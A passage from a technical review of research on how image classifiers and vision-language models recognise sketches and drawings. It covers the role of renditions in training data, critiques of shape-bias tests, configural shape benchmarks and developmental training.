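ImageNet also contains renditions, which make up at least 0.4% of its training images, or about 5,000. To see whether these matter, the researchers trained some ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet images that their classifier had accepted as natural, and others on random ImageNet samples of similar size. They found no significant difference on any test set. The few drawings in ImageNet therefore do not seem to explain why a ResNet-50 recognises as many as 24% of sketches.

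### How many renditions a model needs

The model trained on the random web sample did almost as well on renditions as the one trained on the set with 13 million of them, although the researchers estimate that the sample contains only about 4.5 to 8 million. Each additional rendition may help less once a model has seen several million. Going from 13 to 16 million added only 1.3 points. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test these separately, but they expect images that combine photographic and drawn content to help a great deal.

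Another experiment varied the ratio of renditions to natural images while keeping the total number of images fixed. The best overall result was the point furthest from the origin on a plot of accuracy on natural images against accuracy on renditions. The best ratios were between 1:3 and 1:1, so renditions made up between a quarter and a half of the training images. This range stayed the same across dataset sizes. The measure gives equal weight to both kinds of image, so someone who mainly needs to classify natural images would want fewer renditions.

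They also added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests. Photographs therefore teach a model something useful for drawings, such as what an object looks like and which name goes with it, but a model seems to need some drawings before it can make full use of this. Image for image, renditions raised accuracy on rendition tests much more than photographs did.

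### Sketches of other objects

Removing all renditions removes sketches of the tested objects, sketches of other objects, and other kinds of art together. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated these in smaller experiments. They added selected styles and classes from DomainNet to a base dataset of mostly photographs, keeping the total number of images comparable. The training data always included photographs of every tested class but, except in the last row, no sketches of those classes.

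| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles | 30.1% |
| The same art, and sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same art, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The same art, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

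The difference between the first and last rows is 24.8 points. Other kinds of art alone closed 43% of this gap, and adding sketches of unrelated objects raised that to 70%. Much of the benefit of drawings therefore does not depend on having seen a drawing of the same object. Training on sketches of one object can help a model recognise sketches of another, provided that the training data also includes photographs or other art of the second object.

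Sketches of other DomainNet classes, however, lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show only certain objects, and those objects are also possible answers in the test, the model may choose among them whenever it sees a sketch. They therefore replaced these sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images whose classes were not possible answers, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. This supports their explanation, but the new sketches also came from a different source and showed different objects, which may have contributed to the gain.

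The results suggest that CLIP did so well after the removal of close matches in 2023 because its training data still contained millions of renditions, including sketches of other objects, much as in the row with 36.9%. Kempf and colleagues propose this interpretation, but say that it needs further analysis to exclude other causes.

Experiments by Kempf and colleagues also qualify the claim that captions do not matter. CLIP models were consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures, and the researchers suggest that the richer information in captions could be responsible. The ordinary classifiers still improved with more kinds of art, so the benefit of varied art does not depend on CLIP's form of training.

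### Why doodles did not benefit

Kempf and colleagues trained a model on photographs and other art of every class, but on doodles of only some classes. It recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from the others.

The captions were the first suspected cause. Half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a dog", which could have encouraged the model to treat doodles as a separate group. With only captions that did not mention style, the model's final descriptions of doodles became more similar to those of other images, but accuracy on the missing classes fell to 0.7%.

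For each class and style, they then identified the neurons that most influenced the prediction and traced which neurons in earlier layers influenced those. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons and connections with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. The model seems to have learned a partly separate way of recognising doodles, which worked for the classes it had seen as doodles in training but could not use what the model had learned about other objects. The shortcut that affected sketches may also have contributed, since the doodles in training came from classes that were also possible answers.

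A doodle is little more than a rough outline. If training on drawings had taught the model to recognise shape in general, doodles of some objects should have helped it recognise doodles of others. Distorted outlines cannot fully explain why they didn't, because the model recognised half of the doodles in familiar classes.

### Other differences between the training sets

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in their datasets, so removing renditions may also have removed objects that are more common in drawings than in photographs, as dragons probably are. But a shortage of the tested objects cannot explain most of the 23-point gain from adding renditions, because the natural and rendition tests largely use the same ImageNet and DomainNet classes. If LAION-Natural had too few examples of those classes, the model trained on it should also have done badly on photographs.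 Instead, it scored higher on them than the other three models.

Removing drawings also removes the captions that describe them, so a model trained on LAION-Natural may not learn what "a sketch of a dog" means. Kempf and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this being the main cause of poor performance on drawings, since their ordinary classifiers were trained without captions and still benefited from art.

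Another concern is that all the LAION models used the same architecture. Kempf and colleagues obtained consistent results with a ResNet-50, two kinds of vision transformer and a different contrastive loss, but their training sets had only about 0.5 to 10 million images. No one has run the full comparison on a collection as large as CLIP's. The forgetting experiment by Son and colleagues avoided retraining, but it lowered accuracy by more than 7 points on DomainNet's photographs and 14 points on its clip art, so it cannot isolate the effect of drawings.

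The experiments also do not show how drawings help. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not measure shape bias, and they defined renditions by their lack of fine texture, so almost every image in LAION-Natural has texture that a network could use. Adding 13 million renditions makes drawings familiar to the network, but it also adds millions of images that the network cannot classify by natural texture. The renditions could have helped in either way, or both.

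Mayilvahanan and colleagues released their trained models, so other researchers could run the cue-conflict test on them. If the models trained with and without renditions had a similar shape bias, a greater preference for shape could hardly explain the 23-point difference between them. A higher shape bias in the models trained with renditions would be harder to interpret, because familiarity with drawings can also raise the shape-bias score.

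## Whether the shape-bias score measures what drawings demand

The cue-conflict test would show which cue those models prefer, but not how well they recognise an object from its shape alone. A network with a higher shape bias can therefore be worse at recognising drawings. Suppose two networks each see a cat with elephant skin and then a line drawing of a cat. The first answers "elephant" and then "cat", because it can recognise a cat's outline but gives more weight to the skin when both are present. The second, which has the higher shape bias, answers "cat" and then gets the drawing wrong. It ignores elephant skin, perhaps because it never learned what elephant skin looks like, but it needs colour and shading to recognise the cat.

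Some real networks resemble these two. Gavrikov and Keuper's B1K network recognised far more sketches than their noise-trained network, despite its much lower shape bias. Shape accuracy on cue-conflict images does not isolate the ability to recognise shape either, because a network also has to ignore the texture to get those images right.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict images:

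- The texture is not pure. It brings along colour and pieces of contour, so an image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair may also contain parts of a chair's outline.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object. CNNs add up local evidence from the whole picture, so this favours texture answers.
- People answered by clicking on icons that show each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

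The researchers instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline but leaves large parts intact, while a 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts too. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names instead of icons.

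The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original photographs people and networks kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
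| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 usually failed to recognise shuffled photographs. A network that relied mainly on texture should have succeeded, because a shuffled photograph of a cat still contains its fur. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. Training data also affects which cues networks use, as ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture.

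However, the changes behind the 80% and the 28% were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, a bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates straight borders between the pieces, which could confuse a network whichever cue it uses. Networks with modern training may cope better partly because some were trained on images with missing squares. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these last two problems.

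Burgert and colleagues disagree with Geirhos and colleagues partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would say it is full of local shape. Under either definition, the standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on small details and much less on the overall outline.

These results make it harder to blame poor recognition of drawings on missing texture alone. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on filtered photographs, but its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is 32% of its accuracy on photographs. The comparison is loose, because the filter leaves colour and some texture in place, and 16 categories are easier to tell apart than 1,000. But most drawings in ImageNet-Sketch keep their local shape, so we might expect a network that relies on local shape to do better. One possible reason it doesn't is that contours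 look different in drawings. A contour in a photograph usually separates two regions of different colour or brightness, whereas a pen line often has blank paper on both sides.

### Testing shape and texture in separate images

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* replaces the mixed images with pictures that each contain one cue. Its benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, have distinctive shapes, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have distinctive textures. To make a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them to remove any larger structure.

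Participants who tried to name both cues in the original cue-conflict images identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. On the new images, people identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The human shape bias of 0.96 may therefore be high partly because people could not identify some of the textures.

REFINED-BIAS also uses a different score. It looks at where the correct class comes in the network's ranking of all the classes it knows, instead of reducing the answers to 16 categories. With rᵢ for the rank of the correct class on shape image i, and N for the number of images,

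shape sensitivity = (1 / N) · Σ 1 / rᵢ.

If the correct class comes first, second and hundredth on three images, shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Texture sensitivity is the same calculation for the texture images. Shape preference is still a ratio, shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, but the separate sensitivities show whether it rose because the network got better at shape or worse at texture.

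This changes several conclusions. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, which is almost no preference. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more accurate on photographs tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so a network can become more sensitive to shape without becoming less sensitive to texture.

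An experiment with compressed networks shows how misleading the original score can be. Storing a network's numbers with fewer bits saves memory but damages the network. As the researchers reduced each number from 32 bits to 2, the networks' shape preference on cue-conflict images rose while their accuracy on photographs fell. REFINED-BIAS showed that the networks were losing sensitivity to both shape and texture.

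REFINED-BIAS comes closer than the original test to measuring what drawings demand, since its shape images are in effect line drawings. But a network could also do well on these images because it is familiar with line drawings, one of the problems cue-conflict images were meant to avoid. The shape and texture images also show different classes, so a difference between the two sensitivities could simply mean that clocks are easier to recognise than strawberries. The preference score also gave mixed results when the researchers included classes with less distinctive shapes or textures.

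They judged the benchmark partly by whether it gave the expected results, such as a higher shape preference in networks trained on images with altered textures. It did, although they had only three such networks. When they applied Burgert and colleagues' method to the same networks, it showed a shift towards texture instead, so the proposed replacements for the cue-conflict test do not yet agree.

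### The case for the original test

Shuffled photographs and white contours on black look very unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so a network may fail on them just because the images are unfamiliar. Cue-conflict images are imperfect, but they reduce this problem because they contain colour, shading and detail across the whole picture.

People and networks also saw the same images, so unclear images alone would not explain why people's answers matched the shape so much more often than the networks'. The texture in the background and the outline icons probably widened the gap but seem unlikely to have produced all of it, since people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to report the texture. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) found in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* that children also rely heavily on shape in cue-conflict images, although these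 children pointed to icons too.

Burgert and colleagues' results are also compatible with the original finding, because a network can do well without texture and still follow texture when it conflicts with shape. The cue-conflict test measures how the network responds to such conflicts, which should matter more for the sculptures, plush toys and embroidery in ImageNet-R than for line drawings.

### Recognising the arrangement of parts

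Shape also includes how an object's parts fit together. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Baker and Elder tested this in 2022 by cutting silhouettes in half, flipping the bottom half and rejoining the halves. This keeps most local contours but breaks the overall shape. The method does not work for symmetrical objects, and silhouettes leave out everything inside the outline.

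*Visual Anagrams* uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in the other an elephant. An image generator creates both pictures at once, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each step combines the change that would make one arrangement look more like a wolf with the change that would make the other look more like an elephant.

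A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs.

Random guessing among nine categories would get both pictures right in about 1 pair in 81. A model cannot raise its score by losing the ability to use texture, because the two pictures contain the same pieces.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and a vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet training scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained on images and text, scored 77.8%, although the two transformers were about equally accurate on photographs. BagNets, which can use only small patches, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the contours that form where neighbouring pieces meet are not enough to solve the task.

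The researchers also limited which patches of the picture DINOv2, a web-pretrained transformer, could compare. The score fell sharply when each patch could use only its close neighbours in the middle layers, but hardly changed when it could use only more distant patches. The model seems to recognise these objects by combining information from widely separated parts of the picture.

Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. Across 86 models, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on Stylized-ImageNet improved ResNet-50's recognition of sketches by about 6 points, but this gain probably has little to do with greater sensitivity to how parts fit together. Better use of small contours, or familiarity with art, would explain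 it more easily.

The anagrams are themselves renditions, since the image generator was told to make paintings in simple black paint on a grey background. SigLIP and other web-pretrained models may have an advantage because they have trained on many paintings. A lack of such training can't explain why stylized training helped so little, because stylized images also look painted. *Visual Anagrams* relates the configural shape score to results on noisy photographs and several other tests, but not to accuracy on sketches or cartoons.

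### The same drawings shown to people and networks

Researchers can compare people and networks on the same drawings without asking which cue they prefer. For *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022), a professional artist drew 42 objects in two styles. The "drawings" closely follow the contours in a photograph of the object, while the "sketches" are simpler and distort some contours and proportions. People typed a one-word name for each picture. The network was VGG-16, a CNN design from 2014.

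| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 79% | 50% | 14% |

With stylized training, the network recognised 21 of the 42 drawings instead of 6, without losing accuracy on photographs. This is a much larger gain than ResNet-50's on ImageNet-Sketch, though the test is small. The improvement on sketches, from 1 to 6, was not statistically significant.

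Singer and colleagues also compared which objects the network's layers represented as similar. In the ImageNet-trained network, these similarities were much the same for drawings and photographs up to the middle layers, but diverged in the later layers. Training on stylized images reduced this divergence, which supports the idea that reliance on texture contributes to it.

The later layers still contained information about the objects in drawings, but in a form that did not match the one the network used for photographs. A simple classifier trained on these layers' responses to some drawings could tell natural from man-made objects in other drawings, while a classifier trained on responses to photographs could not do this for drawings.

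The researchers then retrained only the later layers, using about 51,000 images from ImageNet-Sketch. The network became as accurate on drawings as on photographs but remained poor at the distorted sketches. Training on drawings therefore helped mainly with accurate drawings, much as training on edge maps helped with careful sketches but hardly at all with doodles.

Singer and colleagues measured accuracy on an old network, so their figures give little evidence of what current models can do. The same applies to a 2018 paper in which Baker and others argued that deep convolutional networks do not classify objects by their global shape. According to Huber and colleagues, a 2021 comparison by Geirhos and others suggested that very large training sets mattered most in making networks as robust to distorted images as people are.

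*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent networks on 24 subjects, each shown as a photograph, a realistic line drawing and a minimal cartoon. A fish in the cartoon style might be just an ellipse and a triangle. For each picture in one style, the 24 pictures in another style were ranked by how similar the network's internal descriptions of them were to its description of the first picture. The matching picture would have an average rank of 1 with a perfect network and 12.5 with guessing. The best network, a version of DINOv3, achieved 2.2.

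Networks with more training data generally did better, but the training method predicted the results more strongly. The DINO methods, which learn from images without labels, did best, followed by CLIP's image-text training and then by ordinary classification. The effects of data and method are hard to separate because the networks trained by ordinary classification usually had the smallest training sets. Pajot and colleagues say that the networks fell short of people, but they assumed that people would match every picture correctly and did not test this.

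Pretraining can make a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. The University of Toronto's *Visual abstraction and neural representations* used an image generator to turn photographs of scenes into line drawings, then tested whether the closest match to each drawing belonged to the right category. It did 97.9% of the time for DINOv3 and 25.5% for MAE, another pretrained model, although both were vision transformers of the same size and patch size. These figures are not comparable with those on ImageNet-Sketch because the drawings are machine-made and show scenes.

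People, by contrast, can use simple outlines from an early age. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that, in an experiment simple enough for toddlers, children recognised silhouettes of familiar objects about as well as realistic images. They did worse with blurred images or small patches.

### Training that imitates the development of sight

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that imitate human sight, starting with a newborn's and gradually reaching an adult's at a simulated age of 25. Early images are blurred and nearly colourless, and lack faint contrasts.

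To remove faint contrasts, the program breaks each image down into wave-like patterns of different widths, deletes the weak ones and rebuilds the image from the rest. At a simulated age of t months, it deletes patterns weaker than

T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t / λ, 1),

where P is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, C is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings that the researchers choose. As t and C rise, the threshold falls and more detail remains.

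On ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range. A version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. The shape-bias figures are medians of the scores for the 16 categories, so they may differ somewhat from a score calculated over all images together.

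Contrast had the largest effect. A balanced version had a shape bias of 0.85, while limiting only contrast gave 0.73 and limiting only sharpness gave 0.41. Shape bias was lower when the network received the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order, so the benefit does not come only from training on a wider range of images.

Besides the cue-conflict test, Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 images in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape, such as a forest arranged to look like a cat. For each image, they checked whether the network named the shape or the scene.

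| Model | Named the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized images | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50, developmental training tuned for shape | 36.2% |

The developmental network in this table learned from ImageNet, not ecoset. It named the scene in 20% of the images, compared with about 60% for other models. The stylized network, in contrast, did poorly at finding hidden shapes despite its high shape bias. Lu and colleagues therefore warn that a network that scores high on the cue-conflict test does not necessarily recognise objects by their shape.

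Finding hidden shapes is a different task from recognising drawings, because a network has to ignore a detailed scene to find the shapes, whereas a drawing usually has a plain background. CLIP's ViT-B/32 model named few of the hidden shapes, but it recognised more than half of DomainNet's sketches in Son and colleagues' tests.

The 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper tests none of the developmental networks on sketches or cartoons. Its other tests use damaged photographs and images altered to fool the network. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* describes a related method that starts with blurred, grey images and gradually adds sharpness and colour. The paper's listed tests include cue-conflict images and silhouettes, but not sketches or cartoons.

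Developmental training might help with ink drawings, because removing faint contrasts leaves mainly strong edges. But adversarial training also raised shape bias and often lowered accuracy on sketches, so the score of 0.90 is not enough to predict an improvement. The ImageNet version was trained on the same 1,000 classes that ImageNet-Sketch uses, so researchers could test it on those drawings without further training.
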